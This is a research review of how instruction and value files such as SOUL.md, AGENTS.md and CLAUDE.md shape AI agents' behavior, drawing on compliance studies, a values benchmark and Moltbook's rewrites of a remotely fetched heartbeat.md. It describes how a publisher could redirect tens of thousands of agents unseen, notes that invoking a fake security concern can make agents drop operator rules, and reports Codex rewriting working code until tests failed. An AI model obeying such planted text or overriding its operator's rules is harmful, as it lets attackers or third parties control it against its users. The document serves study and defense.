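The 28-fold range depends on Oracle. Without it, the SOUL.md agents range from 84.25 to 261.47 words, a factor of 3.1, not far above the 2.3 for models. The researchers also designed the four characters to be as different as possible and told Oracle that one precise sentence beats a paragraph, whereas nobody designed the five models to differ in length. A milder set of characters would have produced a smaller range, so comparing the two ranges can't show that the file matters more than the model. The experiment does show that an operator who wants a terse agent can get one by asking for it in SOUL.md.

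The model seems to affect how many communities an agent takes part in at least as much as the value file does. Among five agents with identical default files but different models, three took part in eight, six and five communities, while Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 never left the General community. Wilson and colleagues credit the control's broad interests to the default prompt rather than the model, but the two agents that stayed in General had the same default files.

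However, the control differed from these four agents in more than its model. The control and the four characters received a timer message telling them to engage "per your SOUL.md personality," while the agents on other models were told only to "engage with the platform." The AGENTS.md group got a third version, which pointed to their operational rules. No agent ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with the neutral message, so it is unknown how much of the gap between Gemini and the other models came from the wording. Comparisons among the four other models don't have this problem, and those models still differ by a factor of 2.3 in length. The SOUL.md wording probably also made the file's effect stronger than it would be in ordinary use, where operators don't remind their agents of the file every 20 minutes.

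Each condition also had only one agent. Hundreds of sessions give a precise average for that agent, but they don't show how much a second agent with the same settings would have differed. For example, an agent that came across a lively discussion on its first day might have stayed in that community all week.

Ghost had fourteen cautionary rules, including ones to prefer short replies, avoid strong opinions and think carefully before joining a new community. Yet it took part in eleven communities, more than any other agent, and wrote the longest messages in its group. It also used slightly more contradicting phrases than Maverick, which had instructions to express opinions. Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost took part in so many communities because, without a memory, it formed no attachment to particular ones. This fits Sentinel, which had the same cautions and a memory and took part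 in only four. But Drifter had no memory either, and it took part in five, fewer than Maverick, which had the same autonomy and a memory. With only one agent per condition, chance explains the pattern about as well as memory does.

The measures capture style much better than values, and none of them shows whether an agent keeps secrets or asks before it acts. The four character files left out the default SOUL.md's lines about private information and asking before external actions, although similar rules remained in AGENTS.md. Wilson and colleagues therefore removed protective lines from four agents, but they did not measure whether this had any effect. Oracle also had conflicting instructions. Its file set a preferred pace of one post or comment per long session, while the shared routine called for comments every time. A count of Oracle's messages would have shown which instruction the model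 followed, but the published results don't include one.

### Removing the file altogether

Researchers can also test a value file by removing it, as an MIT team did in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026). The team gave a coding agent a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent had no task, and software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. Thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours there with a SOUL.md that described them as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring. They climbed hills, stacked towers, laid out patterns and bowled with the rock.

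To test how much this behavior depended on the description, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without SOUL.md and with a shortened system prompt. Because they changed both at once, the comparison can't isolate the effect of SOUL.md. The sample was also small, and sorting behavior into a fixed list of activities could hide differences in emphasis. A capable model with nothing to do on an island and constant prompts to continue might well explore with or without the file.

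Oracle's file on Moltbook was different because it contained instructions to do something that Gemini did not do with the default text. Removing a file shows how much it adds to the model's own tendencies, but not whether the model would follow a file with the opposite instructions. Several lines in OpenClaw's default template, such as those on private information, probably repeat what providers train their models to do. Deleting such a line might change little, even though reversing it could change a lot.

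### Whether agents obey instruction files

Researchers have studied obedience more closely in coding agents, which read files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md at the start of a session. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested an instruction that no agent would follow by accident: begin the body of every function with the comment "@tracked." Without the instruction file, agents wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions. With a standard 250-line file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 67.7% of functions.

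That is clean evidence that file text causes behavior, because the comment never appeared without the file. But agents can break even trivial rules. Following this one required no judgment or trade-offs, yet about a third of the functions lacked the comment.

McMillan then varied the file over 1,650 sessions to see what increases compliance. The file's length, the rule's position, the number of instruction files and the presence of a contradictory rule had no detectable effect. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file. It was 63.7% without a second file that banned comments inside functions and 64.1% with it. The evidence is weaker for position and number of files, where the study could have missed effects of up to about six percentage points.

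These results suggest that moving a protective line to the top of SOUL.md, or trimming the text around it, may not help much. The agent's task mattered more. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a button and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar.

Compliance also fell within sessions. Each additional function was associated with 5.6% lower odds that the agent would include the comment. At that rate, an agent that starts at 70% compliance (odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33) would fall to about 57% after ten more functions (odds of 2.33 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 1.31). The actual decline was uneven, with much of it in the first few functions, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it, but it gives some reason to check whether protective lines become less effective when an agent works for hours.

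### Compliance in real projects

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents treat the varied instructions people actually write, rather than one artificial rule. It examined 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of code changes) that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex made while those files were in force. The researchers used one language model to extract the instructions and another to write small programs that checked whether a commit complied. They could check 2,053 instructions this way.

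Average compliance was 59.8%, but few instructions were close to it. For 54.4% of instructions, agents complied in every relevant commit, and for 37.3% they complied in none. The other 8.3% fell in between. Part of this split arises because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so they could only score 0% or 100%. Among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other.

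The researchers inspected a sample of the checking programs by hand and found that only 71.3% correctly implemented their instruction. Many of the faulty ones treated an example in the file as a strict requirement, which made measured compliance too low. Most of the accepted programs also reported success when a commit contained nothing relevant. The researchers filtered out such commits, but any they missed made measured compliance too high.

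Compliance doesn't prove that the file had an effect, because an agent may name variables the way CLAUDE.md specifies simply because the surrounding code does so. Voria and colleagues had no comparison group without the file, so McMillan's study is better evidence of cause. They also couldn't compare models cleanly. Copilot followed 66.0% of its instructions on average, Claude Code 52.2% and Codex 51.2%, but the three worked on different projects with different rules.

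Their method also misses most protective lines. It can only check instructions that leave a trace in the code, and rules such as running the linter (a tool that looks for errors) or asking the user before acting leave none. Only 18 of the 2,053 instructions concerned security, and average compliance with those was 58.6%.

If the all-or-nothing pattern extends to value files, some protective lines would work nearly always and others hardly ever, rather than each working, say, 60% of the time. An operator would have to test each line to find out which kind it is.

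### When the file and the surroundings disagree

OpenClaw copies SOUL.md only once, so the copy can become outdated as the framework and the user's life change. Instruction files for coding agents can become outdated too. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small software projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might ask for `print` to report progress while the code used `logging`. Each convention was requested by the file in some projects and used by the code in others, so a model's preference for one convention could not favor the file overall.

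Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project. They followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex changed working code to fit the file, and after 17 of those runs the project no longer passed its original tests.

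Xu and Wu reversed the result by adding one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to every project. In that sentence, they told the agent to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagree, and to report each conflict. With this addition, 91.4% of choices followed the code, and neither agent rewrote existing modules.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how models receive information. The agent software presents the instruction file as an instruction, but the model sees the code only as tool output. Providers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a malicious web page can't take control. The added sentence worked because it was an instruction and addressed this conflict. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't test the training directly.

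The same reasoning applies to SOUL.md, which OpenClaw places in the system prompt. An agent might still follow the old file even after noticing that its user now works differently. But a single sentence stating which source takes precedence can apparently affect the agent's behavior more than a full rewrite of the file, and an operator could add one without finding every outdated line.

On two subjects, money and configuration, Claude Code did not follow the file most of the time. The money rules were about how to store amounts, and some methods cause rounding errors. Training may have given the model a firm preference for the method it treats as correct. If so, this is an early sign that file text has less influence where such a preference exists.

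### What is known about values themselves

Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested values more directly than experiments on code conventions or message length do. Their benchmark, *Agent-ValueBench*, has 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments. Each task implicitly puts two values in conflict, so the agent has to favor one through its actions. Psychologists checked two example solutions for every task, one for each value. A language model then compared the agent's actions with a list of expected behaviors and gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each behavior.

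The score for a value in one task is

adherence = 10 × Σ(*w* × *y*) / (2 × Σ*w*),

where *y* is the number of points for a behavior and *w* is its weight. A score of 10 means that the agent did everything the value called for. To rank the values, the researchers treated each task as a contest between two of them and estimated a strength θ for each, so that

P(value *a* beats value *b*) = θₐ / (θₐ + θ_b).

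The first step was to run 14 models in ReAct, a bare framework in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. ReAct adds no value file like SOUL.md, so the results come fairly close to showing what training alone produces. The models' average scores across five moral values were similar, all between 5.94 and 6.27, and care or loyalty ranked first for 11 of the 14. But the models differed widely on particular values. On respect for authority, Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.09 and Grok 4.20 scored 7.80.

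Dong and colleagues moved Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 from ReAct into Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, and the scores changed, often considerably. In OpenClaw, conformity rose by 2.62 points for Sonnet, 1.12 for GPT-5.4 and 0.58 for Kimi. Conformity here means restraint from actions that might harm or upset others or break social expectations. It is the value closest to the protective lines in OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, so that text may have contributed. But OpenClaw also has its own built-in prompt, tools and agent loop, and no comparison changed SOUL.md alone.

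The researchers argue that changing the framework shifts values about as much as changing the model family. In 74% of cases, a model's score on a single value varied by more than a point across the four frameworks, and in 26% it varied by more than two. They compare this with gaps of 0.33 to 1.25 points between models. That comparison is lopsided because the gaps between models are differences in averages over many values, which vary less than single scores.

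A fairer comparison uses single values for the same three models, taken from the published scores for 14 everyday values in ReAct. The three models differ by more than one point on about half of these values, and by more than two points on none. The framework therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice among these three models, although the two comparisons use partly different values. The differences are much larger across the full set of 14 models.

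The effects also depended on the combination of framework and model. Codex lowered closed-mindedness in GPT-5.4 from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised it in Kimi from 4.18 to 7.67. An operator therefore can't work out an agent's values by adding a fixed "framework effect" to the model's known values.

### Steering values with text

Dong and colleagues also tried to change the models' values. For each of the three models, they chose a ranking of the five moral values as different as possible from the model's own. They gave the model this ranking in a prompt when using ReAct and in a skill file when using one of the other frameworks.

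With the prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values were in exactly the right place, only slightly better than the average of one expected from a random order. With the skill file, the average was 3.7, and GPT-5.4 in Codex reproduced the whole order. Sonnet's score for purity in Claude Code rose from 3.50 to 9.17 with a skill file.

The researchers conclude that skills steer values better than prompts. But they tested the two methods in different frameworks, and the figure for skills uses the best framework for each model. The advantage could come from the skill file, the framework or the selection of the best result. The experiment does show that written text can overturn a model's usual moral priorities, at least in simulated tasks, so an agent's values probably depend on its files as well as its training.

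Agent-ValueBench therefore separates the model's influence from the framework's for three models, but it does not isolate the influence of the value file. Its results also give a reason not to measure that influence with questionnaires. When Dong and colleagues turned the same items into multiple-choice questions, the models showed different priorities from the ones they acted on as agents.

### Trained values against file text

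Text in the value file has the clearest effect on behavior that training hasn't settled, such as "@tracked" comments or whether to write nine words or 260. Models resist the text more when it opposes a trained value.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tests whether agents follow a constraint in the system prompt under opposing pressure from their surroundings, such as comments in the code. Across three models and three pairs of values, agents readily abandoned constraints that went against security or privacy. They mostly kept constraints that protected security or privacy, although one model, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from privacy.

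Xu and Wu's agents, by contrast, followed the instruction file over the code nine times out of ten. The difference is probably that the choice between `print` and `logging` is a matter of convention, whereas models are trained to prioritize security. A comment that appeals to a trained value can apparently override instructions that would usually take priority. An attacker could therefore invent a security concern to make an agent disregard its operator's legitimate rules.

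This suggests that some lines in a shipped value file have much more influence than others. The style lines in SOUL.md should have a large effect, as they did on Moltbook. A line against leaking private information agrees with training, so it may add little in ordinary use. If any protective line depends on the file, it is probably the rule about checking before public actions that nobody requested, because general training can't teach a model whether a particular user wants to see a blog post first. No published experiment has tested that rule, so this is an inference from other kinds of instructions.

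### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would compare three versions of SOUL.md: one with a particular protective line, one without it and one with its meaning reversed. For the rule on public actions, the reversed version would tell the agent to go ahead without checking. The researchers would have to make the same change in AGENTS.md, because its near-copy of the rule could otherwise hide the effect of deleting the original.

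Each agent would then get a task that gives it a reason to break the rule, in a simulated setting where nothing reaches the public. For example, a user might ask for help getting a project noticed, and the agent would have access to a working blog account. The experiment would measure whether the agent publishes without asking. All three versions are needed because deleting the line tests whether the agent still asks without it, while reversing the line tests whether the agent follows the opposite instruction.

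| Agents publish without asking | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rarely, with all three versions | Training governs the behavior, whatever the file contains |
| Rarely with the line or without it, often with the reverse | The default repeats the model's own tendency, but other text could override it |
| Rarely with the line, often without it | The shipped line prevents the behavior |
| Often, with all three versions | The model ignores the line |

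To separate the file's effect from those of the model and the framework, researchers would run every version of the file on several models, in both OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, with the same opening message. If each agent runs independently and gives one yes-or-no result, they would need about 170 agents per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 35%. Three versions, three models and two frameworks make 18 conditions, or roughly 3,000 runs. Dong and colleagues ran more than 60,000, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

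## What happened on Moltbook when shared instructions changed

Nobody has run such an experiment on OpenClaw's value file. But in early 2026 the publisher of Moltbook repeatedly rewrote the instructions of tens of thousands of agents at once, and researchers compared what happened before and after each change. This evidence comes from real use rather than simulated tasks, but it is much harder to interpret because nobody held anything else constant.

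Moltbook, a discussion site modeled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in communities called submolts, and people are only supposed to watch. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, count more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. However, Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that some people appeared to be posing as agents.

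### How one publisher reached the agents

Operators join by sending their agent a link to Moltbook's skill file, skill.md. The agent reads the file and registers an account, and the operator confirms ownership with a post on X. The file also contains an instruction to add an entry to the agent's own HEARTBEAT.md, the checklist that OpenClaw works through when its timer starts a session. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original entry. An agent that had not visited for at least four hours was to download another file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server "and follow it." In early February, Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes.

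Agents fetch Moltbook's heartbeat.md when they check in, so every agent that still does so receives an edit on its next visit. The operator doesn't have to approve the change and probably won't know about it. Changes to the SOUL.md template, by contrast, don't reach existing agents.

Within days of the launch, Willison warned that the site's owner could turn on its users or that someone could break into the server. ClawHub, a registry of OpenClaw skills, attached a similar warning to a Moltbook skill. Control of heartbeat.md presumably passed to Meta when it acquired Moltbook in March 2026. A copy of the skill in Open Skill Index's *Awesome-omni-skill moltbook* sends agents to a different organization's code repository for their routine, so an operator may not be using Moltbook's own file.

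The line in SOUL.md about checking before taking unrequested public actions gives little protection here. The operator asked the agent to join, and the agent's own checklist includes an instruction to follow whatever the file contains, so a model could reasonably treat every later post as something the operator requested.

Some of Moltbook's instructions spread more slowly. Agents saved skill.md on their own computers when they joined, and in a later edition Moltbook merely invites them to download it again "anytime." New agents get an edited skill file at once, but existing agents get it only if they fetch the new copy. The check-in interval is also stored locally, in an entry in HEARTBEAT.md, so an agent that joined in January could have kept visiting every four hours unless it received an instruction to change the entry.

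### Six changes in 40 days

For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments made between 27 January and 9 March. They tracked when the instructions changed using 41 snapshots from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages: 27 of skill.md, 12 of heartbeat.md and two of rules.md, a file of limits that Moltbook added in February. They found six changes and compared the seven days before each one with the seven days after (four days after for the last change).

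| Date | Change | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Check-ins every 30 minutes, not every few hours | Posts that received a comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | First-day caps of 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | Actions on an agent's first day: 32.91 to 3.96 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the general community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day: 24,055 to 4,167 |
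| 25 February | Math puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser advice on following others | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629 |
| About 1 March | New heartbeat.md, with a rule against posting out of routine | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not. They report that agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became an explicit step in the checklist.

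Two of the rules that Zerhoudi and colleagues call hard constraints are only text, which a model can ignore. The February rule reads "Do NOT post cryptocurrency promotion, NFT, or financial spam in m/general," and the March one "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." If these lines caused the declines that followed, written instructions can change what agents do. The limit on comments had no visible effect, even though it is the kind of rule that Moltbook's software enforces, at least in the later edition of the skill file. The researchers suggest that an influx of new agents hid any effect. The results don't divide neatly into hard rules that worked and soft ones that failed, and several have other explanations.

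### New agents on their first day

First-day activity fell by 88% after the caps of 8 February, the largest percentage drop of the six. Posts per new agent barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.57. Almost all of the decline was in comments and other actions, which fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4.

The caps don't explain these numbers well. They allowed 20 comments, so obeying them didn't require an agent to nearly stop commenting. An average of 3.57 posts also means some agents exceeded the limit of three, unless the researchers defined the first day differently from Moltbook's 24-hour period.

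A change in who was joining fits the data better. The number of new agents in the comparison rose from 24,478 before the caps to 68,629 after them. One day after the caps, Moltbook had a rush of posts that "minted" a cryptocurrency token, which means they claimed new units of it by including a fixed line of code. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 356,389 of these posts on 9 February, 96% of everything posted that day. An account set up to mint tokens would post a few times and comment on nothing, which is what the average new agent did that week.

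The minting may also explain why the share of posts that received a comment collapsed after 5 February, when more frequent check-ins should have produced more comments. The rush happened during the following week, and a line of minting code gives other agents little to reply to. Moltbook had also just restarted. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), it went offline on 1 February and came back two days later, and every agent had to log in again.

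The February edit could have multiplied an agent's visits by eight. Operators pay for the model calls for each visit, so the publisher could raise their bills by changing one number.

### The cryptocurrency rule

Cryptocurrency posts in the general community fell by 83% after the rule of 14 February, but their share of that community's posts only fell from 40.5% to 35.7% because other posts declined too. The post counts and shares imply that the community's total fell from about 59,400 posts a day to 11,700, and that posts on all other subjects fell by about 79%. If cryptocurrency posts had declined at the same rate, there would have been about 5,100 a day instead of the actual 4,167. The rule therefore seems to explain a reduction of at most about 18% from that level.

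The week before the rule also included the minting rush, which would probably have died down anyway. The rule was in skill.md, which existing agents were not scheduled to download again.

The share of cryptocurrency posts continued to fall, to 15.1% in the week before 25 February. It then jumped to 53.1% in the week after and was still 48.4% in early March, although none of the six changes withdrew the rule. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that promoters either got past the new puzzles or took advantage of the looser advice on following. The later edition of the skill file describes software that automatically removes such posts unless a community allows them. The date Moltbook turned this on is unknown, so some of the February decline could reflect deletion rather than agents obeying the rule. The rebound suggests that the software either came later or caught few posts at first.

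### The puzzles and the new checklist

The math puzzle of 25 February is an enforced setting, since a post stays hidden until the agent solves the puzzle. Daily posts still rose by 160%, and the share counted as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%, so Zerhoudi and colleagues consider the puzzle a failure.

Other agents may never have seen most of the surge. The share of posts that passed verification fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, so verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day. Most of the added posts were still awaiting verification, and under the rule they should have stayed hidden.

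The puzzle data also make the dates uncertain. In the week before 25 February, 10.9% of posts had already failed verification, so Moltbook's software was probably checking posts before the skill file mentioned it. An archived file shows when the wording changed, but the software may have changed earlier or later. The same uncertainty applies to the caps on new agents.

The March redesign is the best test of a fetched file's effect, because the new text was in heartbeat.md itself. Daily posts fell by 48%, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the drop directly to the line telling agents not to post out of routine. That line may well have helped, but the comparison starts from the surge of late February, and even after the drop, agents posted 45% more per day than before the surge. The researchers also split their data at 5 March, when the archive captured the new version, although they think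 Moltbook introduced it around 1 March. Some of the "before" days may therefore belong after the change.

The same redesign made replying to comments on one's own posts the agent's first priority. The share of threads in which the original author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%, though it should have clearly risen if agents do whatever becomes an explicit step. Zerhoudi and colleagues think four days was too short, but an agent that checked in every half hour would have gone through the new file about 190 times by then. The redesign also told agents to upvote everything they enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell slightly.

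### Accounts that never read the file

Many Moltbook accounts probably never followed heartbeat.md. Three of them produced 2.2 million posts and comments, more than a quarter of the total in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data. Among the 100 busiest accounts that were still active at the end, 26% of the gaps between consecutive actions were shorter than a second. A language model working through a checklist can't read and write that fast, but a simple script can. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) found that people could post by script through agent accounts, and recorded a burst of about 5,000 posts in one minute.

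A software limit applies to scripts and agents alike, while a sentence in heartbeat.md can only influence an agent that reads it. Limits would therefore look more effective than advice in totals that include scripts, even if every agent followed the advice.

The population also turned over quickly. Of the 53,809 accounts with at least five actions, 92.7% took no action in the last two days of the data, so a before-and-after comparison mostly compares different accounts. There was also no control group of similar agents that kept the old instructions. Moltbook could easily create one by serving the new heartbeat.md to a random half of its agents. Agents whose copy of the skill points to another publisher's file might also serve as a rough comparison group, if there are enough of them.

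The evidence is better for the more basic claim that the schedule drives agents' activity. Li found that agents acting on their own post at regular intervals that match OpenClaw's heartbeat schedule, and that this pattern breaks when a person prompts them. Li used these breaks to trace the origins of the site's most famous episodes, such as agents founding religions, and concluded that they were overwhelmingly the work of people.

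### The word "general"

The example posting commands in Moltbook's instructions named the same community, "general," in all 41 snapshots. Each command had to name a community, and "general" was a sample value that nothing in the examples recommended. The general community received 831,889 posts, 63.4% of the total, while half of the site's 5,400 communities had two posts or fewer.

Much of this was spam. Token minting made up 64.1% of the posts in the general community, and Zerhoudi and colleagues calculate that without it the community's share would drop to about 23%:

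0.634 × (1 − 0.641) ≈ 0.228.

This calculation removes the spam from the general community but leaves it in the site's total. Taking the same posts out of both gives

(0.634 × 0.359) / (1 − 0.634 × 0.641) ≈ 0.38,

so the general community had about 38% of the remaining posts. The figure would be higher still without the minting posts in other communities. Even 38% is a remarkable share for one community among 5,400.

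It is also unclear whether the spam should be excluded, because anyone writing a minting script needs a working example of the posting command, and the example in Moltbook's files would have sent the script's posts to "general" too.

The pattern resembles the default effect in people and the experiments in which models kept a number that someone had already filled in. It is weaker evidence than those experiments because the example never changed, so there is no earlier behavior to compare with. "General" is also a natural choice for a post that fits nowhere else. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, the agents followed the researchers' own checklist instead of Moltbook's, and two still never left that community. Using a different community in each of the file's examples would show how much the sample value matters.

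### Do agents act in character?

Moltbook agents also have public profiles, which let researchers compare how agents describe themselves with what they do. For agents with profiles of at least 50 characters, Feng and colleagues measured how close each post and comment was in meaning to the agent's profile. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts about similar things, and then scores how well two lists match, with 1 being a perfect match.

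Any two texts have something in common, so the researchers also scored posts and comments against the profiles of randomly chosen agents. Only 5% of these random pairs scored above 0.698. When they used the profile of the agent that wrote the text, 5.83% of posts and 11.03% of comments passed that mark, so posts matched their own agent's profile only slightly more often than a randomly chosen agent's profile.

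Minting posts make the result for posts look worse than it is, because a line of code doesn't resemble anyone's profile. They made up 57.2% of all posts in the data. If they were equally common among the posts Feng and colleagues tested, about 14% of the remaining posts would have matched, although the threshold for a match would probably shift too.

The match also weakened over time. Among agents active for at least a week, the average score fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Of 9,214 agents with a clear most-upvoted post, 71% moved further from their profile after that post. Feng and colleagues interpret this as agents drifting from their stated character in response to social reward.

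Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, describe agents that seem much more stubborn. They split the history of every agent with ten or more posts into an early and a late half, averaged the number lists in each half, and defined

drift = 1 − cos(early average, late average),

where cos is the same kind of matching score. Drift was generally modest, and it was smallest in the agents that posted most. (Part of that is arithmetic, since an average over many posts varies less by chance, and scripts that repeat themselves hardly drift at all.)

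They then tested whether upvotes changed what agents wrote. For each run of ten posts, they took the best-scored 30% and the worst-scored 30%, and checked whether the next ten posts moved toward the first group and away from the second:

net progress = (change in distance from the worst) − (change in distance from the best).

An agent that learned from feedback would have a positive score. The scores centered on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. After commenting on another agent's post, agents also moved no closer to it over their next 20 posts than to a random post from the same day.

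Most of this is compatible with MoltNet, because Feng and colleagues compare an agent with its profile, while Li and colleagues compare it with its own past. An agent whose profile is about philosophy but which writes about software every day would score badly on the first measure and look very stable on the second. The decline from 0.509 to 0.476 is also small enough to be consistent with modest drift.

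The two studies do disagree about upvotes, and Li and colleagues have the better evidence. The match between agents and their profiles was already declining, so it would tend to be lower after almost any date, including the date of an agent's most popular post. Feng and colleagues had no comparison to rule this out, whereas Li and colleagues shuffled the votes, which directly tests whether they matter.

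Neither result shows that agents ignore their value files. A Moltbook profile is a short public description and may have little to do with the SOUL.md on the operator's computer. Zerhoudi and colleagues similarly found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that suited their profile, but this is even weaker evidence about character because so many agents posted only in "general."

Li and colleagues attribute the agents' stubbornness to the "underlying model or initial prompt," but they did not vary either one. Zerhoudi and colleagues tentatively favor the model as the explanation. They note that 62% of agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology, that the agents shared an agreeable tone, and that neither trait changed with Moltbook's instructions. But none of the six changes concerned profiles or tone, so there was no reason to expect either trait to change. Many agents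 also ran on OpenClaw and started from the same SOUL.md template, which could make them sound alike just as a shared model could. To separate the template's effect from the model's, researchers would need to see the agents' own SOUL.md files alongside their posts.

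## How often instruction files are edited after creation

SOUL.md normally stays on its operator's computer, but instruction files for coding agents are much easier to study. Open-source projects keep AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md in public repositories, which store a project's code and record every change to it, so researchers can count how often people edited a file after creating it.

### The October 2026 census

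For *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) searched GitHub on 16 October 2026 for repositories in thirteen programming languages that had at least 1,000 stars and some activity in the previous 90 days. Of the 22,854 repositories returned, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the main folder. Many had both, usually with one file pointing to the other, so Zarzycki treated their combined contents as one instruction set. The median set has 818 words, about four times the length of OpenClaw's SOUL.md template.

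Of the 5,942 sets with a file history of their own, 81.8% had changed at least once since their creation.

Some of these files started as a tool's draft. Claude Code and Codex each have an `/init` command that looks through a project and drafts an instruction file for it. Zarzycki searched for wording and headings typical of these commands and found them in 948 sets, or 15.8%. Of those, 692 had the exact opening line that Claude Code writes. The true share is probably higher, because some generators leave no recognizable trace and developers can delete the traces left by others.

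Generated sets had changed about as often as the rest, 82.4% against 81.7%, so ready-made text doesn't seem to discourage editing. But Zarzycki did not adjust for age, and older files have had more time to be edited. Also, when a developer deletes the line marking a file as generated, the census counts that edited file among the others. This makes generated files look slightly less edited than they are.

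A file from `/init` is also less of a default than SOUL.md. Someone has to run the command, and the file describes their own project, so they can easily spot a wrong test command or an outdated folder name. OpenClaw automatically copies SOUL.md into every new workspace, and the file contains no errors that obvious.

### Why other counts are lower

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li et al., 2025) studied 2,303 instruction files from repositories where coding agents had already contributed. It found more than one commit for 67.0% of Claude Code files, 59.8% of GitHub Copilot files and 59.4% of Codex files. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster et al., 2026) found less editing. Half of its 155 AGENTS.md files had never changed, and another 23% had changed only once. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam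 et al., November 2026) found a single recorded event for 40.4% of 448 files.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zarzycki | Instruction sets in popular, active projects, October 2026 | 81.8% changed after creation |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Single files in projects that use coding agents, 2025 | 59.4% to 67.0% had more than one commit |
| Mohsenimofidi and colleagues | AGENTS.md files in mature projects, around October 2025 | 50% changed after creation |
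| Shanto and colleagues | Files that appear in coding agents' pull requests | 59.6% had more than one recorded event |

File age probably explains much of the gap between 50% and 81.8%. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues collected their data when AGENTS.md was a new convention, and many of the files had existed for only weeks or months. A year later, Zarzycki found that 80.0% of AGENTS.md files had more than one commit.

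Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, drew his sample from the repositories that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had collected. By the time of his study, 1,558 of 1,867 repositories (83%) had at least one instruction file with more than one version. Part of the increase comes from counting repositories instead of files, since a repository with two files counts if either one changed. The files had also had more time to change since the earlier study.

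The edit rate in Zarzycki's data depends on whether files or whole instruction sets are counted. Only 67.7% of CLAUDE.md files had more than one commit, but 81.8% of instruction sets had changed. Nearly half of the CLAUDE.md files in the census do little more than direct the agent to AGENTS.md, and such pointers rarely need edits. The census also covers only popular projects with recent activity, which have more people to make changes.

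Shanto and colleagues instead took their file histories from a dataset of pull requests by coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change that someone can review before it joins the project. The dataset omits edits that developers made directly and files that no agent's pull request touched, so the 40.4% is not the share of files that nobody ever edited.

Sun and colleagues studied .cursorrules, an instruction file for the Cursor code editor. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found most of these files stayed unchanged after they were introduced. Cursor has since replaced the format with a folder of rule files, so some developers may have moved their rules there and abandoned the old file.

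Madrian and Shea compared employees with the same length of service, but none of these studies compares files of the same age, so the edit rate depends heavily on when the researcher looked.

### People add more than they delete

Most of the recorded edits are more substantial than a typo correction, although one corrected typo is enough for a file to count as edited. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 commits made after a file's creation and found that 92 changed its instructions. Additions appeared in 66 of the commits and changes to existing instructions in 32. The researchers applied their labels for deletions only 19 times. Claude Code files gained a median of 57 words per commit, while the median number of words deleted was below 15 for every tool.

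Most of the 5,396 section heading changes that Shanto and colleagues recorded were also additions (about 80%). For headings about security and secrets, the share was 87%, with 116 added and 18 removed. This suggests that developers don't single out security sections for removal, although these counts don't include lines deleted under a heading that stays in place.

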